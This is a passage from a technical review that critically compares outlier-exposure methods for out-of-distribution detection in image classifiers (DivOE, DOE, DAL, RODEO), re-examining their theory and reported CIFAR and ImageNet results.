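ALOE and DivOE have different purposes. ALOE prepares a detector for an attacker who alters the test images. Chen and colleagues likewise require ATOM to reject an OOD input both in its original form and in the worst version within the allowed range of changes. Here, ε is the limit on how much the attacker can change an image. DivOE's tests have no attacker. Its altered outliers stand in for unfamiliar images that nobody has tampered with, and ε is a setting to tune for the best detection.

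Protection against small changes to known outliers does not necessarily help with new kinds of images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 tests, for example, ATOM did barely better than NTOM, which leaves out the pixel changes.

### A new kind of outlier or a harder copy

Training the network to be unsure about an altered image makes sense only if the image still shows none of the known classes. Zhu and colleagues argue that this condition holds, because the process starts from an outlier and pixel changes rarely alter what an image depicts. ALOE relies on a similar assumption that a small enough change preserves both an image's meaning and its status as ID or OOD.

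This is plausible for the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, because changing each pixel of a tractor photograph by 13 brightness levels will not turn the tractor into a horse. The argument fails only for near-duplicates of ID images, the problem ATOM had with Tiny Images. DivOE further increases the network's confidence on such an image before training the network to be uncertain about it.

But the better this argument holds, the less reason there is to think that DivOE adds new kinds of outlier. Training on an altered tractor that is still a tractor does not expose the network to anything like a zebra. A change large enough to produce an animal might also produce a horse, which would make the training target wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that extrapolation may fail if the outliers start too far from the ID data, or if the technique cannot change the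 images or their meaning enough.

One could reply that coverage matters in the network's feature space rather than in what a person sees. In Zhu and colleagues' plots, the altered outliers lie closer to the ID data than the originals. If zebras have features similar to those of altered tractors, training on the tractors could help the network reject zebras. However, following the gradient can produce any pattern of pixels that raises the loss, including patterns that no natural photograph contains. Neither the five test sets nor the paper's theorem settles the question. The test sets measure far novelty, while the region near the boundary matters most for near novelty. The theorem adapts POEM's two-Gaussian argument and assumes that the altered outliers lie closer to the boundary.

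Two experiments with smaller pools give better evidence. In one, Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of available outliers. In the other, they kept only the easiest ones, judged by POEM's boundary score. The FPR95 scores are for CIFAR-10:

| Available outliers | OE | DivOE |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12.64% | 12.04% |
| 5,000 | 15.16% | 14.41% |
| Easiest 50,000 | 19.87% | 15.95% |
| Easiest 5,000 | 31.28% | 20.96% |

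DivOE helped by less than a point when the pool was merely smaller, and with 5,000 outliers it still did worse than OE with 50,000. It helped by 4 to 10 points when the pool had no difficult outliers. NTOM and POEM did much worse with the easiest 5,000 outliers, at 29.03% and 27.42%, because they could only select outliers already in the pool.

This pattern suggests that DivOE mainly makes harder copies of existing outliers and is a poor substitute for more real images. The evidence is not conclusive, because the easiest outliers may also be less varied in content, and DivOE could then be adding some of the missing variety too.

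### Changing the network's weights instead of the pixels

Before DivOE, Wang, Ye and colleagues tried adversarial pixel changes on outliers and found almost no benefit (*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, 2023). On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 45.24% with the changes and 45.68% with plain OE. They altered every outlier, which may be why they missed the gain that Zhu and colleagues got from altering half. Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute the result to pixel noise being too limited a change to cover the variety of unseen data.

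Their method, DOE (distributional-agnostic outlier exposure), changes the network's weights instead. In a linear model, doubling the weight on a pixel has the same effect as doubling the pixel. More generally, if a layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W, then

W(I + αA) z = W [(I + αA) z]

where I is the identity matrix, A is a matrix of changes and α is their strength. The left side changes the weights, and the right side changes the input by the same factor and leaves the weights alone. Training on an ordinary outlier with altered weights is therefore like training on a transformed outlier that nobody has to construct. Changes in several layers combine, so the implied transformation can be much more complex than added noise.

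At each step, DOE looks for a change in the weights that makes the network perform badly on the outliers compared with the best it could do under the same change. It computes the outlier loss with the altered weights and uses that loss to update the original weights. All outliers in a batch share one weight change, whereas DivOE finds a separate change to each image. DAL also trains on a worst case, but limits how far the outlier distribution as a whole may move.

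DOE allows larger transformations, but the simple argument that an altered tractor is still a tractor no longer applies. DOE never generates the implied images, so nobody can inspect them, and Wang and colleagues assume they are valid OOD inputs.

In the reported CIFAR-100 results, DOE lowered FPR95 to 25.38%, from 45.68% with OE. Part of that difference comes from the detection score, since DOE used the largest logit and OE used MSP. When both used the largest logit, FPR95 fell from 35.95% to 25.38%, which is still a much larger improvement than DivOE's over OE.

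Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce that advantage on CIFAR-100, where they measured 30.69% for DOE and 27.67% for OE. On CIFAR-10, DOE was clearly better, at 7.39% against 13.76%. The two groups used somewhat different test sets, but their results also differ on iSUN, which both used. In CIFAR-100 tests with the same type of network and Tiny ImageNet as the pool, Wang and colleagues found that OE wrongly accepted 48.40% of iSUN images, while Zhu and colleagues found less than 0.1%. A difference in how they shrank the images could explain this gap.

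Adding DivOE to DOE lowered FPR95 from 7.39% to 6.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.69% to 20.26% on CIFAR-100. However, about four fifths of the CIFAR-100 gain came from iSUN and resized LSUN, where DOE had made many errors and plain OE almost none.

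## Training on the worst outlier distribution within a set distance

DivOE limits how far each outlier can move but doesn't determine how far outliers need to move to cover unseen novelty. Qizhou Wang, also the first author of the DOE paper, and colleagues addressed this question with DAL (distributional-augmented OOD learning) at NeurIPS 2023. DAL treats the training outliers and the real OOD data as two distributions, measures the distance between them, and trains on the worst distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the training outliers.

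### The distance between two distributions

DAL uses the Wasserstein distance. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it as the lowest cost of reshaping one pile of dirt into another, where moving dirt costs more the farther it goes. A probability distribution has a total mass of one, so the cost is the average distance that the mass must move under the cheapest plan:

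W(D, D′) = lowest average of c(x, x′) over all ways of pairing the mass in D with the mass in D′

Here c(x, x′) is the distance between two points.

Suppose half of the training outliers lie at 0 on a line and half at 2, while half of the real novelties lie at 1 and half at 5. Moving the outliers at 0 to 1 and those at 2 to 5 gives the smallest average distance, so W = (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Swapping the destinations would give an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

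Wang and colleagues also considered f-divergences, which compare how much probability two distributions give to the same points. Every distribution within a set f-divergence of the original outlier distribution contains only the same outliers, with different weights. Training on the worst of these distributions would resemble selection, because it could give the most difficult tractors more weight but could not move them closer to a zebra. A Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ, also includes distributions over new points.

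### Why the error can grow with the distance

Suppose the outlier loss changes by at most L for each unit that an input moves. L is called the Lipschitz constant. If the mass moves by W on average, the average loss then changes by at most L × W. Wang and colleagues use this fact to bound the error of OE on novelty it has never seen. In simplified form:

error on ID and real OOD data ≤ lowest achievable error on ID data and auxiliary outliers + αLW + sampling error

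The weight α sets how much the OOD part counts. The sampling error shrinks with more ID images and outliers, but αLW does not. If the novel images will be of zebras, more images of tractors and sofas therefore improve the guarantee only up to a point. Yao and colleagues' bound for diverseMix also has a term for unseen novelty, but that term measures disagreement between detectors instead of distance.

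Wang and colleagues take a larger distance to indicate worse detection, but the bound shows only that a larger distance weakens the guarantee. W does not depend on direction, so it is large for novelty that lies far from both the training outliers and the ID data, even if the network rejects that novelty easily. For example, zebras could be closer to the training outliers than handwritten digits are and still be harder to detect.

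### From a search over distributions to a search over points

DAL replaces the average outlier loss in OE with the worst average loss in the ball. It looks for the network weights that minimise

ID loss + α × highest average of ℓ(x′) over all distributions D′ with W(D′, training outliers) ≤ ρ

where ℓ is the OE loss. A computer cannot search through every distribution in the ball, but the problem has an equivalent dual form, which Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used to defend networks against attack:

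worst average loss = lowest value over γ ≥ 0 of [γρ + average over outliers of φ_γ(x)]

φ_γ(x) = highest value over x′ of [ℓ(x′) − γ c(x′, x)]

The penalty γ applies to each unit of distance an outlier moves. For a fixed γ, we can treat each outlier x separately and find the point x′ where the loss minus the total movement penalty is highest. A small γ makes φ large because outliers can move far, and a large γ makes γρ large, so the best γ balances the two.

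For example, take the loss ℓ(x) = 2x on a line, with ρ = 0.5. Moving an outlier one unit to the right raises its loss by 2 and adds a penalty of γ. If γ is below 2, the loss minus the penalty grows without limit as the outlier moves right, so φ is infinite. If γ is 2 or more, moving the outlier never increases this difference, so φ is 2x. The total is lowest at γ = 2, where γρ = 1, so the worst mean loss is the original mean plus 1.

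Shifting every outlier to the right by 0.5 gives the same answer, because it raises every loss by 1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) shows more generally that the worst increase is at most the radius times the Lipschitz constant, here 0.5 × 2, and equals that product if the loss can keep rising at its steepest rate.

### Why a few outliers can move far

The ball limits only the average movement. With four outliers in the example, one could move by 2 while the other three stay where they are. The average movement would again be 0.5, and the mean loss would again rise by 1.

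Which outliers move makes no difference with a linear loss, but it can matter a lot with other losses. Suppose positions run from 0 to 2, all the outliers start at 0, and the loss is zero up to position 1 and then rises linearly to 1 at position 2. If no outlier may move more than 0.5, none reaches the part where the loss rises, so the worst average loss is zero. In a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5, a quarter of the outliers can move all the way to 2, which gives an average loss of 0.25.

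DivOE limits how much each image can change, which is stricter than limiting the average change. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, treat a per-image limit as the extreme case in which the distance between distributions is the largest movement instead of the average. They note that an attacker with a limit on the average is stronger, because it can make small changes to images near the decision boundary and use the rest of the allowed change on images farther away.

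Moving outliers by different amounts also allows the ball to include distributions closer to real novelty. Suppose real novelty lies at a distance of W = 20 from the training outliers and ρ is 10. The ball then contains a distribution in which half of the training outliers have become real novelties and the other half are unchanged. This distribution is at a distance of W − ρ = 10 from real novelty.

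### One training step

DAL fine-tunes a trained classifier. It perturbs the outliers' features instead of their pixels. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) had already used a Wasserstein ball in feature space, and Wang and colleagues argue that a search over pixels takes longer and easily gets stuck. On CIFAR, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 ID images and 256 outliers, and compute the features e(x) of each outlier.
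2. Give each outlier a perturbation p, which starts as very weak random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Change p ten times, each time following the gradient that raises ℓ(e(x) + p) − γ‖p‖₁. Here ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the features.
4. Raise γ if the average ‖p‖₁ in the batch is above ρ, and lower it if the average is below ρ.
5. Update the network on the ID images and the perturbed outliers.

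The formula for step 4 is

γ ← γ − β(ρ − average ‖p‖₁)

For CIFAR-10, ρ is 10 and the rate β is 0.01. If the outliers moved by 14 on average, γ rises by 0.04, which makes movement slightly more expensive in the next batch. The algorithm then keeps γ between 0 and a maximum, γ_max. (The printed formula for this, min(max(γ, γ_max), 0), always gives zero and would remove the penalty. The paper's text describes the intended range, which corresponds to max(min(γ, γ_max), 0).)

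All outliers in a batch have the same penalty weight γ on distance, so those whose loss rises steeply can move farther than the rest. No step returns p to the ball if it leaves, and γ changes slowly, so in practice ρ is a target for the average distance over many batches, not a strict limit.

### What a larger ball costs

Wang and colleagues' main theorem bounds the error of a network trained this way:

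error on ID and real OOD data ≤ lowest achievable worst-case error in the ball + αL × max(W − ρ, 0) + sampling error

When ρ = 0, the bound is the same as the one for OE. As ρ grows, the second term shrinks, and it disappears once the ball reaches the real OOD data. But the first term grows, because the network has to do well on more distributions at once.

These two effects can cancel out. In the example with ℓ(x) = 2x and α = 1, a radius of 0.5 reduces the second term by 2 × 0.5 = 1 but also raises the worst mean loss by 1. The first term grows by at most αL per unit of ρ, so up to ρ = W the guarantee for DAL is at least as good as the one for OE, apart from the sampling error. It is better only if training produces a network whose worst-case loss rises by less than L per unit of ρ. Beyond ρ = W, enlarging the ball has only drawbacks.

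### Results on CIFAR

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier pool and MSP as the detection score. They tested it on house numbers, textures, Places365, LSUN and iSUN. These are the average FPR95 scores from 2023:

| Method | Epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 10 | 4.67% | 43.14% |
| OE | 50 | 3.07% | 37.35% |
| DAL | 50 | 2.68% | 29.68% |

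The paper's main comparison is between the first and last rows, where DAL lowers FPR95 by 1.99 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.46 on CIFAR-100. But DAL trained for 50 epochs, five times as many as OE. When OE also trained for 50 epochs, the gap shrank to 0.39 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.67 on CIFAR-100. Longer training explains about four fifths of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and over two fifths of the improvement on CIFAR-100.

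Chance also somewhat favored DAL in the main comparison. Over five runs on CIFAR-100, DAL averaged 30.17% and OE 41.47%, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.61 points. The table reports 29.68% for DAL, which is its best run, and 43.14% for OE, which is worse than all five of its repeated runs. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is still far too large to be due to chance.

Almost three quarters of the 13.46 points come from two test sets. FPR95 fell from 46.73% to 19.35% on house numbers and from 47.97% to 26.05% on iSUN. It fell by only 5 points on Places365 and barely changed on LSUN.

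Some of DAL's advantage over OE comes from comparing the two methods with MSP. OE improved a lot with better detection scores, whereas DAL did about equally well with MSP, energy and ASH. With ASH, which prunes a network's activations before scoring, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 33.82% for OE and 29.73% for DAL.

### Harder novelty

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Wang and colleagues also tested three OOD datasets that they describe as very similar to it. FPR95 fell from 1.75% with OE to 1.39% with DAL on LSUN-Fix, from 6.76% to 5.60% on resized ImageNet photographs, and from 29.40% to 25.45% on CIFAR-100. LSUN-Fix is evidently easy for both methods, but CIFAR-100 is hard, and AUROC on it barely rose, from 94.20% to 94.34%.

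Wang and colleagues attribute the gain on CIFAR-100 to training on outliers close to the ID data. Longer training could explain part of this gain, since it explained most of the gain on the ordinary CIFAR-10 tests and the paper reports no 50-epoch OE score for the harder tests.

The pool also calls for caution, because CIFAR-100 comes from Tiny Images and Wang and colleagues describe removing only the images whose labels match the ID classes. If images of CIFAR-100's classes stayed in the pool, the networks trained on the kinds of object treated as novel in the test. This would help both OE and DAL, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it would make the test a poor measure of performance on unseen near novelty.

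### Changing the radius and the search

Wang and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.01 to 100. The table gives FPR95 for two of their many combinations of settings, with γ_max = 10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100:

| ρ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.91% | 33.10% |
| 0.1 | 2.98% | 32.25% |
| 1 | 2.56% | 30.40% |
| 10 | 2.58% | 31.70% |
| 100 | 95.48% | 87.47% |

Training fails at ρ = 100, as expected from the theory when the ball is much too large. Below that, the radius matters surprisingly little. With ρ = 0.01, the outliers should hardly move, because ρ limits the sum of the changes to all the features. Yet FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was about 4 points lower than with 50 epochs of OE.

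A likely explanation is that the outliers left the ball. The penalty γ‖p‖₁ has the same slope however small p is, so with a step size of 1 and a large γ, a perturbation can jump back and forth across zero instead of settling there. The cap on γ also limits how strongly the penalty can pull outliers back. If the outliers did leave the ball, ρ is a poor measure of the range of outliers the training covered. Measuring how far they moved would show whether this happened.

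The search itself matters. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 30.38% with ten ascent steps and 36.47% with only random noise, which is close to the 37.35% for OE. Random noise helped much less here than with DivOE, probably in part because DAL's noise is so weak. Searching longer did not help, as FPR95 was 32.01% after 50 steps and 33.07% after 100.

DAL was robust to a step size of 100 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 that step size raised FPR95 to 95.07%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe DAL as robust even to extreme settings, including this one.

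### Results on ImageNet

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison on ImageNet, with part of ImageNet-21K as the pool. DAL reached an average FPR95 of 46.57% with MSP. The paper lists OE's average as 52.60%, but it lists the same number for OE on SUN (scenes), one of the four test sets. The four printed OE scores average 47.93%. One of the two 52.60% entries must be wrong, so DAL's gain over OE was either 1.4 or 6.0 points.

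With MSP, DAL had a higher error than POEM (44.93%) and DOE (41.86%), although Wang and colleagues state in the appendix that it beat all the other methods. DAL had the lowest error, 31.71%, when they combined it with ASH, compared with 50.68% for ASH on a network trained without outliers. They do not report OE with ASH on ImageNet, so it is hard to tell how much DAL contributed to this result.

On iNaturalist, FPR95 was 72.72% for MSP without outliers, 73.87% for OE and 74.23% for DAL. Neither training on the auxiliary outliers, as OE does, nor training on the worst distribution within a set distance of them, as DAL does, improved detection of unfamiliar plants and animals.

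### How far the guarantee reaches

W is unknown because the real OOD data are unknown. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for shifted data, but it assumes an upper limit on the distance that is "known to the user", which a developer using DAL does not have. Wang and colleagues chose ρ by testing on held-out images from the same pool as the training outliers. The distance between those two sets is close to zero, so the test cannot show how large the ball must be to include real OOD data.

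W might not be measurable even with a sample of real novelties. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the distance between N samples and the distribution they came from can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d) in d dimensions. The WideResNet has 128 features, so at that rate halving the distance would take 2¹²⁸ times as many samples.

The theorem's sampling error is also a problem. In the version Wang and colleagues work out in detail, one part of this error grows with the square root of the number of weights per ID image. Their network has about 2.2 million weights, or 44 for each of CIFAR's 50,000 images, so the bound is probably too loose to rule out even a very poor detector. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of worst-case training still overfits because the ball doesn't account for sampling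 error.

A more fundamental problem is that the ball, like diverseMix's mixtures, may include ID data, because nothing in its definition excludes the known classes. The search also targets points where the network is most confident, and a well-trained network is most confident on ID data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when γ is too small, the perturbed features can occupy regions that should belong to ID data, and they rely on a suitable ρ to prevent this.

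For near novelty, there may be no suitable ρ. Suppose novel zebras lie at a distance of 10 from the training outliers, and ID horses lie at a distance of 1 from the zebras. The horses are then at most 11 from the training outliers. A ball with ρ = 10 is large enough to include the zebra distribution, but it also includes one that is at least 10/11 horses, or about 91%. This radius removes the term for unseen novelty but forces the network to treat horses as outliers, which makes the worst-case error large. The trade-off is easier for far novelty that lies in a different direction from the ID data, although the ball grows in all directions.

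The search also does not find the worst distribution. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst input to a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. DAL makes the problem much simpler by searching over features, which pass through only one more linear layer before the softmax. The loss is then convex in the features, meaning that it curves upwards. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the worst average of such a loss over a Wasserstein ball is exactly the ordinary average plus ρ times the steepest slope.

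If features could take any value, solving DAL's inner problem exactly would amount to plain OE with a penalty on the weights of the last layer. The worst distribution would leave nearly all the outliers in place and move a tiny share extremely far away, so it would add almost no useful variety. Real features have limits, and ten ascent steps instead produce moderately altered copies of the outliers. DAL may therefore work partly because its search is incomplete. That would fit the finding that 50 or 100 steps did worse than ten.

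Finally, the theorem measures distance in a fixed space, but the features change as the network trains. If all the features double and the last layer's weights halve, the prediction for every image stays the same, but a perturbation of size 10 changes the logits only half as much. The worst-case loss can therefore fall without any improvement in detection. The perturbed features may also not correspond to any possible image, in which case the network is trained on inputs it will never receive.

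In one experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of changing features by freezing everything except the last layer, so the ball stayed in the same space throughout training. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 50.09% with OE and 43.37% with DAL, so DAL's advantage does not depend on the network rescaling its features. Both methods did much better, however, when the whole network was trained.

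## Whether diversity and difficulty can be separated

Methods meant to make outliers more diverse usually also change how difficult the outliers are. DOS picks a difficult outlier from each cluster, DivOE pushes outliers towards the boundary, and DAL searches for the perturbed features with the highest loss. If one of these methods beats random selection, we can't tell from the score alone whether the improvement came from diversity or difficulty. The papers also use "diversity" to mean at least four different things, only some of which can vary independently of difficulty.

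### Four meanings of diversity

| Meaning | Where it appears | Can it rise while difficulty stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of a selected subset | DOS | Yes, if other regions have equally difficult outliers |
| Number of kinds of object | Yao and colleagues' test with fewer categories | Yes, if the new kinds are as difficult as the old ones |
| Dispersion of a training batch | DivOE | In principle, but not the way DivOE creates it |
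| Radius around the outlier distribution | DAL | No, if training looks for the worst case |

Spread is the easiest kind of diversity to separate from difficulty. Suppose the features of the ID data fill a small disc, and the difficulty of an outlier depends only on its distance from that disc. Ten outliers at distance 2 are equally difficult whether they all lie in one direction or form a ring around the disc, but the ring is much more spread out. In a real pool, the most difficult images may all lie on one side, in which case selecting a more spread-out set means accepting easier outliers.

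The number of kinds of outlier can also rise without changing the difficulty. For the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, replacing half of the zebras with wolves adds a kind and probably leaves difficulty about the same. Replacing those zebras with lamps also adds a kind, but makes the set easier. Most experiments that add categories don't control for this change in difficulty. DiverseMix's theorem doesn't separate the two effects either, because it can't be used to compare two different sets of the same size.

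DivOE makes a batch more dispersed by making some of its images more difficult. It leaves half of the batch alone and moves the other half towards the boundary. Moving images in random directions would also disperse the batch, but without aiming for difficulty, and random noise did give part of DivOE's gain.

A larger radius cannot lower the worst-case loss, because the larger ball contains every distribution in the smaller one. If difficulty means loss on the current model, DAL's training outliers therefore cannot become easier as the radius grows, provided the search finds the worst-case distribution. Separating distance from difficulty would require training on an arbitrary distribution at a given distance instead of the worst one.

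### Altering half of the outliers or all of them

Zhu and colleagues try to separate the two properties in an appendix to the DivOE paper. They call the training outliers "informative" when DivOE alters all of them (r = 1) and "diversified" when it alters half (r = 0.5). The FPR95 scores seem to favour diversity by a wide margin:

| ID data | None altered (OE) | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
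| CIFAR-10 | 13.76% | 11.66% | 22.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.67% | 24.80% | 43.18% |

But setting r = 1 also removes every unaltered outlier from training. DivOE's loss weights the altered and unaltered groups equally, so unaltered outliers have half of the total outlier weight whether r is 0.1 or 0.9, but none when r = 1. Taken literally, the formula also halves the total weight on outliers when r = 1.

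The scores on individual test sets suggest that FPR95 rose because the ordinary outliers were missing. About 70% of the increase over OE on CIFAR-100 comes from cropped LSUN, an easy test set for OE. FPR95 on that set rose from 4.84% to 60.99% when DivOE altered every outlier. A network trained only on heavily altered outliers is not directly trained to give uncertain predictions on ordinary photographs, and may learn to recognise the pixel changes instead.

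If mixing altered and ordinary outliers were valuable in itself, altering all of them should do worse at every strength. Zhu and colleagues' detailed results don't show this. Here ε is the most that any pixel can change:

| ε | CIFAR-10, half | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-100, half | CIFAR-100, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 12.90% | 12.14% | 25.59% | 24.98% |
| 0.01 | 12.26% | 11.58% | 29.06% | 30.52% |
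| 0.05 | 11.69% | 22.05% | 24.29% | 43.21% |
| 0.125 | 12.05% | 25.66% | 24.94% | 49.69% |

With the weakest changes, altering all the photographs worked slightly better than altering half on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it still did at ε = 0.01. A weakly altered photograph is more difficult than the original but still looks much like it, so it can probably serve as both an original and an altered example. Altering all the photographs was much worse than altering half only when the changes were strong.

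Altering a tenth of the outliers at ε = 0.05 gave 23.54% on CIFAR-100 and 11.76% on CIFAR-10, about as good as altering half, even though the batch is less dispersed. If the altered images form one group and the ordinary images another, the variance due to the gap between the groups is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the fraction altered. This is 0.25 for half and 0.09 for a tenth. The loss gives both groups equal weight in either case, so the presence of both seems to be what matters.

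A mixture of easy and difficult outliers is diverse in difficulty, but this has little to do with whether the pool contains zebras, lamps or handwritten digits. A better test of variety would keep ordinary outliers in every batch and draw them from either a few categories or many.

Another experiment in the paper has a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues build five sets of 50,000 outliers that they say differ in diversity. Each set contains the same 40,000 easy images plus 10,000 others, and the sets differ only in how close those 10,000 lie to the boundary according to POEM's score. The set with the closest images gave the best detection. They consider it the most diverse because its scores span the widest range, but it is also the most difficult, so the result supports the case for difficulty at least as well as the case for diversity.

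### What the split-half measure captures

Zhu and colleagues also measure the two properties with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that is large when two images are similar and small when they are not:

MMD²(P, Q) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are drawn from P, and y and y′ from Q. If P and Q are the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero.

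They use the MMD between a method's outliers and the original outliers as a measure of how "informative" the method's outliers are. For diversity, they divide the method's outliers in two and compute the MMD between the halves:

| Method | CIFAR-10, to originals | CIFAR-10, between halves | CIFAR-100, to originals | CIFAR-100, between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | – | 0.052 | – | 0.059 |
| NTOM | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
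| ATOM | 0.285 | 0.069 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| DivOE | 0.118 | 0.304 | 0.053 | 0.113 |

The published table lists four methods but only three distances to the originals for each dataset, so the alignment of the rows is partly a guess. OE is probably the method without a distance, since its outliers are the originals. This reading also fits the paper's statement that DivOE scores lower on informativeness and higher on diversity.

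The measure of diversity is puzzling because two random halves of a set have the same underlying distribution. Their true MMD is therefore zero, whether the set contains nearly identical tractors or a thousand kinds of object. The computed value is positive only because the number of images is limited.

That sampling error does contain some information about dispersion. Suppose the kernel gives every image a similarity of 1 with itself, and each half has m images. The simplest estimate of MMD² between random halves then has an average value of

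(2/m) × (1 − average similarity between two different images)

More varied images have a lower average similarity, so the estimate rises, but its average can't exceed 2/m however varied the images are. For a batch of 128 split into halves of m = 64, the limit is 0.031, or 0.18 after taking the square root. DivOE's value on CIFAR-10 is 0.304, above both limits. Random halves are therefore a poor explanation, though they can't be ruled out because Zhu and colleagues specify neither the kernel nor the number of images.

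It seems more likely that one half contained the ordinary outliers and the other the altered ones. DivOE alters exactly half of the batch by default, so dividing the batch in order could easily separate them this way. The "diversity" column would then measure how far DivOE moved the images.

A rough check supports this explanation. MMD is the distance between the average positions of two distributions in a space defined by the kernel. If half of a batch is original and half is altered, the average position of the whole batch lies midway between those of the two groups, so the distance between the groups should be twice the distance from the whole batch to the originals. The ratio in the table is 2.1 for CIFAR-100 (0.113 to 0.053) and 2.6 for CIFAR-10 (0.304 to 0.118). A separate measurement doesn't fit well. It found an MMD of only 0.0208 between original and altered outliers at ε = 0.05,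 though it may have used another kernel or number of images.

If the explanation is right, a batch of tractor images, half of them altered, could score as more diverse than an unaltered batch covering all 200 categories of Tiny ImageNet. The measure would then depend on the same pixel changes that make the outliers difficult, so it couldn't separate diversity from difficulty.

### Outliers that are near and on every side

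*RODEO* separates diversity from difficulty more clearly, at least in theory. It gives one argument for training on outliers near the ID data and another for training on outliers all around that data.

In the argument for nearness, the ID data follow a Gaussian distribution centred at the origin, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The real novelty has the same shape but is centred at a, and the training outliers are centred at a′. The best classifier for the training data puts its boundary halfway between the origin and a′. If θ is the angle between a and a′, and an attacker can move each input by a distance ε, the two error rates add up to

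[1 − Φ(‖a′‖/2 − ε)] + [1 − Φ(‖a‖ cos θ − ‖a′‖/2 − ε)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first bracket is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects, and the second is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts.

Suppose there is no attacker and the real novelty lies at distance 4, in the same direction as the training outliers:

| Distance of training outliers | Boundary | ID rejected | OOD accepted |
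|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Training outliers that are farther from the ID data than the real novelty leave the boundary too loose, and the errors grow as the outliers move farther away. *RODEO*'s theorem covers this case because it assumes that the training outliers are at least as far from the ID data as the real novelty is. The theorem doesn't cover the first row, where the outliers are closer than the real novelty and the total error is as large as at distance 6. It therefore supports making outliers more difficult only up to the difficulty of the real novelty, which a developer doesn't know.

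The earlier example, in which tight clusters lie at a fixed distance but in an unknown direction, comes from Theorem 3.3, the argument for surrounding the ID data. In a two-dimensional version, the ID data are at the origin and the real novelty is somewhere on a circle of radius 2 around them. If all the training outliers lie at (2, 0), the boundary is the vertical line x = 1. Novelty at an angle θ from the horizontal axis has x = 2 cos θ, so the detector rejects it only if cos θ > 1/2, which means it must lie within 60° of the training outliers.

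One cluster of training outliers therefore protects a third of the circle. If the novelty falls anywhere else, the error is 50%, as in the earlier example. Adding a second cluster at (−2, 0) protects another third but leaves 60° gaps at the top and bottom, so the worst-case error is still 50%. With four evenly spaced clusters, every point on the circle is within 45° of one, so the worst-case error falls to zero.

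*RODEO* directly takes the limit of infinitely many clusters spread evenly over the circle, where the boundary becomes a circle of radius 1. The training outliers are always at the same distance, so the improvement comes entirely from their variety of direction. In this example, at least, diversity matters even when difficulty stays constant.

The need for infinitely many clusters is less artificial in higher dimensions. In three dimensions, one cluster protects a quarter of all directions. In 128 dimensions, the number of features in the network DAL used, it protects fewer than one in a hundred million. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 128 ways, but collecting enough photographs to fill every direction may still be unrealistic. The theorem also concerns only the worst direction. If novelty is more likely in some directions than in others, a detector could do well even if the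 outliers don't surround the ID data.

Surrounding the ID data with outliers is not enough if they are far away. Suppose the outliers form a complete circle of radius 5, while the real novelty still lies at distance 2. The boundary has a radius of 2.5, so the detector accepts all the novelty, and the error is 50% again. Diversity and difficulty can vary independently in this model, but neither helps without enough of the other.

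### What the generated outliers show

*RODEO* describes a method meant to produce outliers that are both diverse and difficult. The method finds words close in meaning to the name of an ID class, such as "nail" for a class of screws, and adds phrases for defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to an ID image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in steps, producing an image that matches one of these words or phrases. The amount of noise varies at random, so some outliers stay close to the original image and others change a lot. A filter discards results that still match the ID class too well.

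The paper's ablation replaces these images with outliers from other sources. In each test on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, one class is ID and the remaining classes are novel. All the networks had adversarial training, and these AUROC scores are for images without an attack:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | Head CT scans | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4% | 60.1% | 59.0% | 54.8% |
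| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 90.0% | 61.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet mixed with ID images | 59.4% | 59.6% | 54.4% | 62.6% |
| Generated by RODEO's method | 87.4% | 99.4% | 87.3% | 85.1% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs did almost exactly as well as the generated outliers. The generated outliers did much better on digits and CT scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. This is good evidence that outliers should resemble the ID data in style. It is weaker evidence that diversity helps, because changing the source of the outliers changes their style, difficulty and variety together.

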